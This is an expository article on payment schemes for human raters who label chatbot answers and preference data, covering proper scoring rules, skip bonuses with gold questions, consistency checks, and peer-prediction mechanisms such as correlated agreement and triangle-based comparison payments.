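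Copying a number onto a slider is much easier than judging two chatbot answers, and incentives might help more when people have to think. The experiment partly addressed this by also asking for estimates after participants saw balls drawn from the urn, and showing the incentives still made reports worse. When the correct estimate was some way from both 50% and certainty, 11.6% of reports were exactly 50% in the group with full figures, against 2.9% in the group without. The ordinary quadratic rule, which pays in money, had the same problem in a separate online test. In a conference presentation, *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, Sun (2022) reports that revealing the incentives also increased false reports under a version of the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure for beliefs, because people misunderstood the incentives. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) review the wider evidence in *Evaluating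 Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* and conclude that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful reports.

A bias towards 50% would matter to anyone training on the reports. In the urn experiment, the bias was stronger for chances of 20% and 80% than for 30% and 70%, so an employer couldn't correct it by stretching every report by the same factor. Danz and colleagues also repeated a well-known study of gender and competition. Without the figures, men were about 15 percentage points more confident than women of equal performance that they had won a tournament. With the figures, the gap shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. The researchers could not recover the original pattern from the distorted reports.

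Employers still have reason to pay for accuracy. Every group in the urn experiment stood to win the same $8, so it did not compare paid with unpaid reports, and earlier studies cited in the paper found that paid reports are better. A sensible employer would use a proper rule, tell raters truthfully that accurate reports earn the most, describe the draw in words, and give the formula to anyone who asks. Only one of the 60 participants who saw no figures asked for them. But this approach probably works less well for people who rate for months. Another group began without figures but saw their chances of winning after each round, and within four rounds they were misreporting as often as people who had seen everything from the start.

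Danz and colleagues suggest asking for less precision. An employer who only needs to know whether a belief is above some cutoff can ask that directly and make the wrong choice cost more.

### Letting workers skip

Shah and Zhou designed a bonus that encourages workers to answer a question when their confidence is above a threshold the employer picks, and to skip it when their confidence is below. Some of the questions are gold questions, whose answers the employer already knows, but workers don't know which ones they are. The bonus starts at a fixed amount. Each correct answer to a gold question multiplies it by 1 divided by the threshold, each skipped gold question leaves it unchanged, and a wrong answer to any gold question reduces it to zero.

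Their example has a 50% threshold and three gold questions. The bonus starts at 10 cents and doubles with each correct answer, up to 80 cents. That threshold would be useless for comparing two answers, because everyone is at least 50% sure of their best guess. With a 75% threshold and the same maximum, the bonus would start at about 34 cents and rise to 45, 60 and 80 cents.

A worker who answers when 60% sure has a 60% chance of multiplying the bonus by 4/3 and a 40% chance of losing it, so answering multiplies the expected bonus by 0.8. At 90% confidence, answering multiplies it by 1.2, and at exactly 75% it makes no difference. If the worker's chances of being right on different questions are independent, as the proof assumes, the expected bonus is the product of these factors, and the worker does best by answering every question where the factor is above 1 and skipping the rest. Near the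 75% threshold, wrongly answering or skipping reduces the expected bonus in proportion to the distance between the worker's confidence and the threshold. Under the Brier rule, a false report reduces the expected payment in proportion to the square of the error, so small errors make little difference to it.

Shah and Zhou prove that losing the whole bonus after one mistake follows from a much milder requirement, which they call "no free lunch". Under this requirement, a worker whose attempted gold answers are all wrong gets the minimum payment, which is zero. A worker whose confidence is exactly at the threshold $T$ must also be indifferent between answering and skipping, so the payment for skipping a question must equal $T$ times the payment for getting it right plus $1-T$ times the payment for getting it wrong, whatever happened on the other questions. Suppose a worker gets one question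 wrong and skips another, and so earns nothing. If they had answered the second question at the threshold, their average payment would also have to be zero. Since payments can't be negative, they must earn nothing even if they got it right. Repeating the argument shows that any single mistake wipes out the bonus, and that no other incentive-compatible rule meets the requirement.

The rule also pays very little to people who guess. With three gold questions and two options each, a guesser earns an average of 10 cents out of a possible 80. A rule that added up separate rewards for each question could have the same threshold but would pay the guesser an average of 40 cents. Someone who skips every question still gets the starting amount, which is 34 cents with three gold questions and about 4.5 cents with ten. The starting amount can't be zero, because workers who were unsure about everything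 would then have nothing to lose by guessing.

Careful workers can easily lose their whole bonus. A well-calibrated worker who is 90% sure of each of ten gold answers has a 35% chance of getting any bonus. An error in the employer's answer key would also take away the whole bonus of a worker who had answered correctly.

A version with several confidence levels would suit an employer of preference raters better. Suppose raters can skip a question or answer it as "moderately sure" or "absolutely sure", and the employer wants them to switch between these choices at 60% and 80% confidence. Once the employer chooses one further setting, Shah and Zhou's formula gives multipliers of 1.29 for a correct "moderately sure" answer and 0.57 for a wrong one, and 1.43 and zero for "absolutely sure". A rater with 75% confidence expects a multiplier of 1.11 from "moderately sure", 1.07 from "absolutely sure"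 and 1 from skipping, so "moderately sure" is the best choice. The employer learns that the rater's confidence is between 60% and 80%, which may be as precise as most people can be.

Shah and Zhou tried both versions on Amazon Mechanical Turk in nine tasks, including labelling images and transcribing speech. For each task, 35 workers used each version and another 35 answered every question for a fixed payment per correct answer. Workers who could skip made far fewer errors on the questions they answered, and answers with higher stated confidence were more often right. The total cost was usually the same or lower. Some of the drop in errors is automatic, because people skip hard questions, but the skip version also usually had fewer wrong labels when the researchers took majority votes among 3 to 11 workers, in many cases half as many or fewer.

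The experiment changed the buttons and the payment together, so it can't separate the effect of a skip button from that of the multiplying bonus. A group with a skip button and flat pay would have made this possible. Shah and Zhou call the results preliminary, and say that they would probably not have changed much with moderately different payment amounts, because workers had only brief experience with the rule and little money at stake. The experiments are good evidence that people can usefully separate their surer answers from their guesses, but weaker evidence that this payment rule makes them do so.

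### A bonus for passing gold questions

These tasks have definite answers, such as whether a photograph shows the Golden Gate Bridge. Liu, Cai and colleagues start from preference data, where careful people disagree, and try to pay for effort without asking about confidence. They represent effort by a number $\theta$ that the company can't observe. In one version, $\theta$ multiplies the gap between two answers' scores in the Bradley-Terry formula, so a rater with $\theta = 1$ chooses as careful people do and one with $\theta = 0$ chooses at random. If careful people choose A 75% of the time, a rater with $\theta = 0.5$ chooses it about 63% of the time.

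The company mixes in $n$ gold questions and estimates the rater's level of care, $\theta$, as the value that makes the rater's answers to them most probable. Every rater receives a base wage, and those whose estimate reaches a pass mark also receive a bonus. Raters choose $\theta$ to best balance expected pay against effort, and each further increase in care takes at least as much effort as the one before.

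The chance of wrongly failing a good rater falls slowly as the company adds gold questions, though it would fall exponentially if raters' effort were fixed. Raters ease off when they expect to pass comfortably, and more questions make the result easier to predict. With $n$ gold questions, extra effort changes the chance of a bonus only near the pass mark, within a range that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Raters end up above the mark by roughly $\sqrt{\log n / n}$ and still fail by bad luck with a probability of order $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$. Going from 100 to 400 gold questions reduces these failures by only a little more than half.

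Raters who dislike risk need higher pay to accept a job where careful work can go unrewarded. If they didn't mind risk, a single gold question would be enough in theory. Pay that rises steadily with the average result comes closer to the ideal as $n$ grows, but Liu, Cai and colleagues point out that a pass mark gives the company clearer control over the minimum effort.

To find gold questions, they run a reward model over the unlabelled pairs and keep those where its predicted choice probability is furthest from 50%. On most of six preference datasets, the model agreed with the existing label on over 90% of the most certain tenth of pairs. Some keys could still be wrong, so they suggest having experts check the candidates. An employer who used these questions with Shah and Zhou's multiplying bonus would need to check them very carefully. If 5% of the keys were wrong, a perfect rater answering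 ten of them would lose the whole bonus 40% of the time.

In the Prolific experiment, each rater made nine comparisons about which response was safer. Two were gold questions, and raters who got both right earned a bonus worth half their base pay. When the gold questions looked like ordinary ones, raters who passed were 92.2% accurate on the other seven comparisons and those who failed were 81.1% accurate. With open instructions, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The gap was 11 points in the first case and 7 in the second, a modest difference with 45 raters in each group. Everyone could earn the bonus, so the experiment doesn't measure its effect. The other seven comparisons also had fairly clear answers, so it doesn't show how well the method predicts performance on close calls.

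### Using raters' own answers as the check

Liu, Wang and colleagues, a group with several of the same members, pay raters for judging repeated pairs consistently, which requires no answer key. Suppose a rater judges a share $\eta$ of items carefully and flips a coin on the rest, and a share $\delta$ of the careful judgements are so unsettled that the repeat is effectively a coin flip. The two answers then agree with probability $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\eta(1-\delta)$. If $\delta$ is 10%, a fully careful rater agrees with themselves 95% of the time, and a rater who is careful on 80% of items does so 86% of the time.

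An expert's check is much less informative on close calls. On pairs that divide careful people 75 to 25, the fully careful rater agrees with the expert only 62.5% of the time, as before, and the rater who is careful on 80% of items agrees 60% of the time. The contracts in Liu, Wang and colleagues' model depend on Fisher information, a standard measure of how much each check reveals about effort. By that measure, at 80% care, one repeated pair in this example is as informative as about 26 expert checks, and one known-answer (gold) question that careful people get right 99% of the time is as informative as about 38.

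The advantage of repeated pairs depends on $\delta$ being small. Liu, Wang and colleagues think it should be, because careful people ought to know their own preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues give reason to doubt this, with examples of people giving very different scores to the same response. An honest rater who finds two answers nearly equal may choose differently the second time, and a consistency bonus would penalise them for it. Repeating the confidence question doesn't help much either, because a rater who always enters 75% would pass.

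### Why easy gold questions can't test 75%

Gold questions with obvious answers are good at detecting carelessness. When 99% of careful people would choose the same answer, a rater who is careful on 80% of items chooses it about 89% of the time, a drop of 10 points. On a pair that divides careful people 75 to 25, the same carelessness lowers the rate by only 5 points.

A company that paid raters by Brier score only on obvious questions would learn little about their confidence on hard ones. Raters soon notice that close comparisons are never scored. Since their reported confidence on those comparisons doesn't affect their pay, they have no more reason to think about the confidence slider than they would under flat payment.

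The problem is worse when raters can't tell which questions are gold. Suppose a rater often feels 60% sure, and is right 60% of the time when they do. A few of these pairs are gold questions whose clear answer the rater has only half noticed, and on those their guess is right 85% of the time. Only gold questions affect pay, so the rater maximizes their expected pay by reporting 85% whenever they feel 60% sure. A proper scoring rule elicits what raters believe about the questions the employer will score. Shah and Zhou's guarantee assumes that the gold questions are spread at random among the rest, so an employer who picks the most certain pairs as gold questions can't rely on it.

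Only the employer needs to be certain of the answer. An employer can take a random sample of ordinary factual comparisons, including hard ones, and pay specialists to settle them. A rater may be 60% sure which of two drug doses is correct even though a pharmacist knows. Paying raters by Brier score on this sample gives them a reason to report honestly whether they are 60%, 75% or 99% sure, as long as they can't recognise the sampled questions or share their answers. The employer doesn't need to measure anyone's calibration first, because honest reports earn the highest expected payment on every question. Measuring calibration is expensive, since finding out whether one rater's 75% reports are correct 75% of the time, to within about 5 points, takes roughly 300 scored questions at that level alone.

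Hard questions of this kind are poor tests of effort because careful people often get them wrong, so an employer would also want easy gold questions. Specialists can't supply an answer key for questions of taste or values that the guidelines don't settle.

### Scoring against a panel of raters

For those questions, an employer could pay raters to predict what other people chose, which does have a known outcome. Liu, Wang and colleagues treat the preference probability as the share of the population that would pick an answer, and each label as a random draw from that population. An employer could collect labels from many raters on a sample of ordinary pairs, ask a new rater what share chose A, and pay that rater according to the Brier score of the answer against one randomly chosen label from the panel. A rater who expects that 75% of the panel chose A does best by reporting 75%. None of the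 experiments above paid raters this way, but the incentive is the same as for a question with a certain answer, and it works whether the rater expects a share of 60% or 99%.

The right report depends on the event it is scored against. If the employer scores it against the panel's majority instead of a random member, a rater who expects each of 11 members to have a 75% chance of choosing A should report about 97%, the chance that A wins the vote. Both versions are incentive-compatible, but only the random member gives the employer the share choosing A, which is needed for the Bradley-Terry model.

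A prediction about the panel also can't replace a judgement about quality. The rater who looked up a date is 99% sure that A is right but expects only 40% of others to choose it. If the employer asks which answer is correct but pays a 50-cent bonus for predicting the panel, the rater earns 38 cents on average by reporting 40% and about 21 cents by reporting 99%, so honestly answering the question loses 17 cents. The question and the payment have to refer to the same event. An employer who wants both numbers has to ask for both and find another way to pay for the judgement of quality.

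The reports can also be no better than the panel. If panel members choose at random on a fifth of the pairs, a well-informed rater will predict 70% where careful people would split 75 to 25. Collecting ten labels also costs about ten times as much as collecting one. The payment depends on only one label, so collecting just one from a randomly chosen rater would leave the incentive unchanged. An employer who doesn't need the panel's labels for anything else might reasonably drop the panel and score raters against each other. But the people who supply the answers would then be paid under the same scheme, and may have their own reasons to choose dishonestly.

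## Paying raters for agreement with their peers

In peer prediction, a company pays raters according to how their reports relate to each other, so it doesn't need an answer key. The simplest version is output agreement, in which two raters judge the same item separately and each earns a bonus if their reports match. The ESP game used this rule to score pairs of players who labeled images.

Suppose two raters judge whether a chatbot's answers are High or Low quality. Both see High on 68% of answers, both see Low on 8%, and they differ on the other 24%, split evenly between the two directions. Each rater therefore sees High on 80% of answers. A rater's signal is the quality they see, which they can report or hide.

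### Why matching hides the rarer report

With a one-dollar bonus for matching, a rater who sees High has no reason to lie if their peer is honest, because the peer also saw High with probability 0.68/0.80, or 85%. But when a rater sees Low, the peer saw High with probability 0.12/0.20, or 60%. If the peer is honest, reporting Low earns 40 cents on average and reporting High earns 60, so honesty is not an equilibrium. If both raters always say High, they each earn a dollar every time, compared with an average of 76 cents if both are honest, and the company learns nothing about the answers.

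The company loses valuable information when raters hide Low signals. The figures in this example would arise if about 92% of the answers were good and each rater was right about 86% of the time. A single Low signal then raises the chance that the answer is bad from 8% to 36%. The rater could still sensibly bet that the answer is good, but the company would want to know that someone saw a problem. Peer prediction tries to elicit the rater's signal, which can differ from their best guess about the truth.

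### Scoring the forecast behind a report

In *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004), the rater still reports only High or Low, but the company converts that report into a forecast of what the peer will say. It then pays the rater for the forecast's accuracy under a proper scoring rule. In the example, the forecast probability that the peer will say High is 85% if the rater reports High and 60% if the rater reports Low.

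Under the Brier rule with a one-dollar bonus, a rater who sees Low expects 76 cents from reporting Low and about 70 cents from reporting High. A rater who sees High expects about 87 cents from reporting High and 81 from reporting Low. In both cases, honesty is the best reply to an honest peer, and raters don't have to calculate anything if they trust the company to do the calculations properly. Each lie costs the rater about 6 cents on average, which is the squared difference between the two forecasts. If the signals were less predictive of each other, the forecasts would be closer together and lying would cost less. The company can multiply all the payments by the same number to make careful work worthwhile without changing which report is best.

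The company has to know the prior, meaning how often raters see each combination of signals, and raters have to share its view. Under the Brier rule, the company's forecasts can be somewhat wrong, because a rater does best by choosing whichever forecast is closer to their own belief. Honest reporting remains the best choice as long as the midpoint of the two forecasts lies between 60% and 85%. If the company wrongly assigns a forecast of 40% to Low and 75% to High, the midpoint is 57.5%, and a rater who sees Low and believes 60% does better by reporting High. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the prior from past ratings, which must have been honest. This is reasonable for an established task but difficult when the guidelines have just changed.

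*Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the prior with a language model that predicts one person's written review from another's. On reviews of machine-learning conference papers, expected scores fell when a GPT-4 review replaced a human one, and fell further with a GPT-3.5 review. The method could suit raters who write explanations for their choices. But the experiment scored existing reviews and didn't pay anyone to write better ones, and the models it used to imitate low-effort reviewers are now very old.

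None of this measures how sure an individual rater is. Everyone who reports Low receives the same 60% forecast, whether they found an obvious error or had a vague doubt. The 60% comes from the company's prior, and the rater's report supplies only the direction.

### Why uninformative equilibria always exist

Honesty is an equilibrium under this rule because no rater gains by lying while the others are honest, but another equilibrium pays more. If everyone always says High, each rater earns about 98 cents, compared with an average of 85 cents when everyone is honest. This is an equilibrium because a rater who switched to Low alone would earn only 84 cents. Always saying Low is an equilibrium too, though it pays just 64 cents. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, find that honesty typically isn't the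 best-paid equilibrium of the original method.

No payment rule that depends only on raters' reports can eliminate uninformative equilibria. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) credit this result to Waggoner and Chen in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*. If raters had to choose their reports without looking at the items, they would be playing a game with a finite number of choices. By Nash's theorem, that game has an equilibrium, although the raters may have to randomise. If one rater were then allowed to look, the others' reports still wouldn't depend on the items, so looking wouldn't help this rater predict them and couldn't increase this rater's pay. The same strategies are therefore still an equilibrium when everyone is free to look.

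A company cannot always make honesty pay more than the alternatives. Shnayder and colleagues cite a proof by Jurca and Faltings that with one item, two raters and two possible answers, some uninformative equilibrium pays more than honesty whenever honesty is an equilibrium. Kong and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each rater with all the others instead of just one. Their modified rule makes honesty the best-paid equilibrium when signals take two values, but the company still has to know the prior.

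### Subtracting agreement on different items

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, remove the need for a prior by using several items. Suppose two raters both judge answer 1, while only the first judges answer 2 and only the second judges answer 3. The first rater's payment for answer 1 is

$$\mathbf{1}[\text{reports on answer 1 match}] - \mathbf{1}[\text{report on answer 2 matches the peer's report on answer 3}]$$

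where each bracket counts as 1 if the reports match and 0 if they don't. Two honest raters match on the shared answer 76% of the time. On different answers, they match only by chance, with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. Honesty therefore earns 0.08 on average, or 8 cents for every dollar at stake. Raters who always say High match on both and earn nothing. A rater who tosses a coin also earns nothing, however the coin is weighted, because their reports match equally often on shared and different answers.

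The subtraction also removes the incentive to hide Low. Each report counts once towards the reward for matching on a shared item and once towards the penalty for matching on different items. A rater who sees Low and reports it has a 40% chance of the reward and a 20% chance of the penalty, for an expected net gain of 20 cents. Reporting High gives chances of 60% and 80%, for an expected net loss of 20 cents. The rule in effect subtracts more for more common reports, so a match on Low is worth more than a match on High.

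The three rules compare as follows, in cents per dollar at stake:

| Rule | Sees Low, says Low to an honest peer | Sees Low, says High to an honest peer | Everyone honest | Everyone always says High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | 40 | 60 | 76 | 100 |
| Miller and colleagues, with the Brier rule | 76 | 70 | 85 | 98 |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | 20 | −20 | 8 | 0 |

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that no equilibrium pays more than careful, honest work, even if raters differ in ability. Their proof assumes that careful raters are right more often than not and that raters can't tell items apart before looking at them. One other equilibrium pays the same, because raters match just as often if they all look carefully and then report the opposite of what they believe. This seems unlikely in practice, since raters would have to coordinate on it and would gain nothing.

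Laziness is a more serious problem. If a rater judges a share $e$ of items carefully and tosses a coin on the rest, and the peer does the same with share $e'$, the average payment is $0.08\,e\,e'$ per dollar at stake. The reward for care is therefore proportional to the peer's care, and is zero if the peer tosses a coin on every item. If careful reading costs a rater 10 cents' worth of effort per item, the stake has to be at least $1.25 to cover that effort, even when the peer judges every item carefully.

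Dasgupta and Ghosh show that a few trusted raters, who always work carefully and report honestly, can remove the equilibria in which nobody works. The company doesn't have to know who they are. This doesn't contradict the argument that uninformative equilibria always exist, because the trusted raters aren't choosing reports to maximise their pay. But the stake may have to be very large. If one peer in twenty is trusted and the others toss coins, a careful rater earns only 0.4 cents per dollar at stake, so covering 10 cents of effort would take a stake of $25 per item. A company that already knows which raters to trust would probably do better to use their judgements as an answer key.

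### Reports with more than two grades

Simply requiring an exact match works badly on a graded scale. Suppose raters compare answers A and B on a four-point scale, and each pair of reports occurs with these frequencies:

| | A much better | A slightly better | B slightly better | B much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A much better** | 12% | 8% | 3% | 2% |
| **A slightly better** | 8% | 8% | 6% | 3% |
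| **B slightly better** | 3% | 6% | 8% | 8% |
| **B much better** | 2% | 3% | 8% | 12% |

Each rater uses each grade a quarter of the time, so unrelated reports would put 6.25% in every cell. Honest raters match exactly on 40% of shared items and 25% of different items, and the 15-point difference earns them 15 cents per dollar at stake. If they all replace "slightly" with "much", they match on 72% of shared items and 50% of different items and earn 22 cents, so the payment rewards them for discarding preference strength.

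Shnayder and colleagues prove that exact matching makes honesty the best-paid behaviour if a rater's own honest answer makes every other answer less likely for the peer. That condition is plausible for a question such as whether an animal swims, flies or walks, but not for a scale on which neighbouring grades mean similar things. Shnayder and colleagues tested it on 325,523 grades that students on online courses gave each other on 104 questions. It held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more.

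Their alternative, the correlated agreement mechanism, treats two reports as a match if they occur together more often than chance would predict. For reports $i$ and $j$, the company calculates

$$\Delta_{ij} = P(i,j) - P(i)P(j)$$

from honest signals. A pair scores 1 if $\Delta_{ij}$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and the company again subtracts the score on different items. With two answers, this usually reduces to Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment. In the High/Low example, $\Delta$ is 0.04 for each matching pair and −0.04 for each mismatch.

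Honest raters earn the sum of all the positive values of $\Delta$. No other strategy can earn more, because a score of 0 or 1 can at best include every positive value and exclude every negative one. Ignoring the items earns zero. Shnayder and colleagues call a rule like this informed-truthful, meaning that no strategy pays more than honesty and every strategy that ignores the items pays less. Under a strongly truthful rule, honesty pays strictly more than every strategy except a consistent relabelling of the answers.

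The difference between these guarantees matters a great deal for preference strength. In the table above, correlated agreement counts any two reports favouring the same answer as a match, so only the direction of a preference affects pay. Honest raters earn 22 cents, but so do raters who replace every "slightly" with "much". The rule no longer pays raters to hide the strength of their preference, but it gives them no reason to report it either.

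Now suppose that raters with slight preferences disagree a little more often. "A slightly better" is paired with "B slightly better" in 7% of cases in each order instead of 6%. Each combination of "slightly" and "much" on the same side falls from 8% to 7%, and each match on "much" rises from 12% to 13%. Opposite slight preferences now occur together more often than chance, so they count as a match. Honest raters earn 21.5 cents and those who always say "much" earn 20. The rule now elicits all four grades, although the reward for distinguishing "slightly" from "much" is only 1.5 cents per dollar at stake. In the course data, about half the questions had a pattern that lets the rule separate every grade.

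Even then, the grades are only categories. Correlated agreement can give raters a reason to distinguish "slightly" from "much", but it doesn't give either word a numerical value or a calibrated probability.

The company also has to know which pairs of reports are positively correlated. It can learn this by dividing the items in half and using the reports on each half to set the scoring for the other. Shnayder and colleagues' upper bound on the number of items needed for a given level of accuracy grows with the cube of the number of grades, so it is about sixteen times as large for five grades as for two. Halving the permitted error quadruples the bound.

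### Pay as a measure of shared information

These payments can all be understood in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. It is zero if the variables are unrelated, and it can't rise when someone scrambles or merges the values of one variable without seeing the other, a property called the data processing inequality. If a rater's expected pay has both properties, hiding or randomising signals can't increase it. In the High/Low example, a rater who reports half of their Lows as High cuts their expected pay from 8 cents to 4.

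When raters are honest, correlated agreement pays half the sum of the absolute gaps between how often each pair of reports occurs and how often it would occur by chance. In the High/Low example, the four gaps are 4 percentage points each, and half their sum is 8 points. The best-known measure of dependence, Shannon's mutual information, uses logarithms instead. Kong (2026) notes in *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* that no payment based on a fixed number of items can equal mutual information on average for every possible pattern of signals.

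Kong's earlier determinant mechanism does achieve this for a different measure, without the company knowing anything about the prior or the correlations. With two possible answers, it divides four items that both raters judge into two pairs. If each rater calls one item in a pair High and the other Low, the pair scores 1 when they agree on which is which and −1 when they disagree. Otherwise it scores 0. The payment is the product of the two scores. Always saying High earns zero. Honest raters average 0.08 on each pair in the example, so they earn an average of 0.0064 for four items, or less than a cent per dollar at stake. The guarantee is stronger, but the reward is much smaller, so the company would need very large stakes to motivate careful work.

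In *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026) prove that no payment based on three or fewer shared items can equal a non-zero mutual information measure on average. With two possible answers and four or five items, the determinant measure is the only one available, apart from changes of scale. With six items, there are others. If the company varies the number of items at random, it can use fewer than three on average, but may sometimes need many more.

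Kong extends the lower bound to longer scales. If both raters use $n$ grades, $2n$ shared items are necessary and sufficient, so a five-point scale needs ten and an eight-point scale needs sixteen. If the raters use scales of different lengths, the one with the longer scale must earn zero on average. So a company couldn't use such a payment to reward a rater for five-point ratings by comparing that rater with a peer who only picks A or B.

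Scales that include a tie can also be a problem. When both raters use the same scale, every payment of this kind averages zero if one grade predicts the peer's report exactly as a mixture of other grades would. For example, when a rater says "tie", the distribution of the peer's reports might be halfway between the one for a rater who prefers A and the one for a rater who prefers B. This is a natural pattern for a tie, but it would reduce everyone's expected pay to zero even though the raters' reports are clearly related.

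These limits apply to rules that must work for every pattern of signals. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule needs only two items per rater and three in total because it assumes that raters' signals are positively correlated. Kong also gives a four-item payment that works for scales of any length, provided that raters deviate only by swapping labels or ignoring what they saw. It doesn't cover raters who merge "slightly" into "much", the deviation that an employer collecting preference strength would worry about most.

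### What the raters and items must be like

The guarantees require that raters can't tell in advance which items are likely to be High. Suppose a batch is 80% High overall but contains some easy prompts on which nearly every answer is good. A rater who sees Low on an easy prompt might think there is only a 15% chance that their peer agrees. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, the rater then expects to lose 5 cents per dollar at stake by reporting Low and to gain 5 by reporting High, so they again have an incentive to hide a Low. The company can reduce this problem by taking the different items from prompts of the same kind, but only if it can tell apart the kinds of prompt that raters can tell apart.

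Correlated agreement also works when raters differ in skill, as long as the same pairs of reports are positively correlated for every pair of raters. Questions of value can easily break this condition. If one group prefers religious replies to a bereaved user and another prefers secular ones, two honest raters from different groups may disagree more often than chance and lose money. If a rater's peers come equally from both groups, the gains and losses could cancel out, leaving no reward for honesty.

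Raters must also not know which items they share or the order in which their peers see them. *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* (Frongillo, 2026) studies raters who see a whole batch before reporting. Under the determinant payment, honesty remains a best reply as long as each peer applies the same rule to every item separately. But two raters who both report High, Low, High, Low without looking at the items earn the full dollar every time. Honest raters would average only 25 cents, even if they always saw the same thing and High and Low were equally common. Showing each rater the items in a different random order would stop reports that follow a fixed pattern from matching item by item.

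Shuffling doesn't help if raters coordinate on something visible in the items. Shnayder and colleagues give the example of students who grade essays by length. If every rater calls the longer half of chatbot answers High, they match on all shared items and half of the different ones, and earn 50 cents per dollar at stake under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. Judging quality honestly earns 8 cents in the running example and takes more work. Honesty pays better only if raters' agreement about quality exceeds chance by more than their agreement about anything easier to see could.

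## Peer payments for pairwise comparisons and rankings

Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment subtracts how often two raters agree on different items. This works if those items are alike and unrelated, so that raters agree on them only by chance. Comparisons often break that condition, because a company that collects several answers to one prompt will show raters overlapping pairs. If most people prefer A to B and B to C, they will probably prefer A to C as well, so agreement across these pairs isn't due to chance. The reward for honesty then depends on which pairs the company uses for the subtraction. In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) designed a payment that uses the link between overlapping pairs.

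A company that shows only one pair per prompt doesn't have this problem, because pairs from different prompts, such as two answers about tax and two poems, are unrelated. The older payment should still work if the company randomises which answer appears first. Unlike the newer payment, it needs two raters to judge the same pair.

### A bonus and a penalty from three answers

Suppose a company has three answers to one prompt. The first rater compares A with B, the second compares C with B, and the third compares C with A. Let $s$ be 1 if a rater prefers the answer named first in their pair, and −1 if they prefer the other. For each dollar at stake, the first rater receives

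$$\mathbf{1}[s_{AB} = s_{CB}] - \mathbf{1}[s_{AB} = s_{CA}]$$

The first bracket is a bonus for matching the second rater, and the second bracket is a penalty for matching the third. If the first rater prefers A to B, then A is probably one of the stronger answers and B one of the weaker ones. C will therefore probably beat B, which earns the bonus, and lose to A, which avoids the penalty.

For example, suppose the three answers have scores 1.10 apart, and nobody knows in advance which is best. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 75% of raters prefer the better of two neighbouring answers, and 90% prefer the best to the worst. A first rater who prefers A then faces these chances:

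| What the two peers report | Chance | Pay for reporting A | Pay for reporting B |
|---|---|---|---|
| C beats B but loses to A | 29.6% | $1 | −$1 |
| C beats A but loses to B | 11.3% | −$1 | $1 |
| C beats both or loses to both | 59.2% | 0 | 0 |

A rater earns 18 cents on average by reporting honestly and loses 18 cents on average by lying. The rater loses a dollar only when their report and the other two form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Chen, Feng and Yu show that the best-paid report is always the one most likely to fit with the other two in a single order. If all raters always pick the first-named answer, or toss coins, the bonus and penalty cancel out on average.

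They prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium in which all raters use the same strategy pays more. Among these, only the equilibrium in which everyone reverses their reports pays as much. The proof doesn't cover equilibria in which raters use different strategies, which would take more coordination.

### How strong the transitivity has to be

The proof relies on strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if most raters prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, the majority for A over C is larger than either of the other two. The Bradley-Terry model always has this property. For example, if 75% prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, the model implies that 90% prefer A to C. The proof also assumes that the answers seem equally promising before anyone reads them, and that raters differ only by random noise.

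Honest raters can lose money even when the majority always favours the better answer. In a counterexample from Chen, Feng and Yu, 90% of raters prefer the better of two answers that are adjacent in quality, but only 60% prefer the best answer to the worst. An honest rater would then lose about 11 cents per dollar at stake, and a liar would gain the same amount. This pattern could plausibly occur with chatbot answers. Raters can easily see that one draft corrects a typo in another, but may struggle to compare a short list with a long essay, even if the difference in quality is greater.

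The payment also requires extra labels. To score a judgement of A against B, the company needs judgements of C against both. Chen, Feng and Yu's general method adds all three pairs in both orders, which can require up to six times as many comparisons. A company that randomises which answer appears first could instead score each of three judgements using the other two, which would require three times as many. The company can also train on the extra comparisons, although a reward model probably learns less from three judgements on one prompt than from three on different prompts.

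Chen, Feng and Yu tested the payment on the SUSHI dataset, in which 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi. They calculated what each person would have earned on average over 100 random triples. In a group of 249 women of similar age and background, 76% would have earned a positive amount, compared with about half when random reports replaced everyone's real ones. Among all 5,000 people, 78.5% would have earned a positive amount. Average earnings were about 7 cents per dollar at stake in both groups.

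In the smaller group, strong transitivity held for only 69% of triples, so the payment seems to work despite moderate violations. But the test compared real rankings only with random ones. Someone with unusual tastes might have earned more by reporting the order they thought was popular. The test also used existing rankings and paid nobody, so it can't show how people would respond to the money.

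A second test adapted the payment to friendships on the music site Last.fm. Users would earn a bonus for matching a friend on whether they listen to an artist, and pay a penalty for matching someone who isn't a friend. Of 1,892 users, 76% would have had positive earnings for Lady Gaga and 68.5% for the Beatles. For the Beatles, honest and random reporting paid similar amounts. The test supports the payment's general principle of finding one peer who is more likely to agree with the rater than another. It provides little evidence about preference data, because the users weren't comparing anything.

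### An unfinished proposal for preference raters

Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan (2025), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, build their model around the needs of RLHF. Raters choose how much effort to make as well as whether to report truthfully, and the assumptions about preferences match those of reward modelling. The paper defines three properties of a good payment: uninformed equilibrium incompatibility, ω-Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility and effort competitiveness. Judging by their names, these mean roughly that raters shouldn't be able to settle on ignoring the answers, that honesty should be an equilibrium, and that effort should be rewarded.

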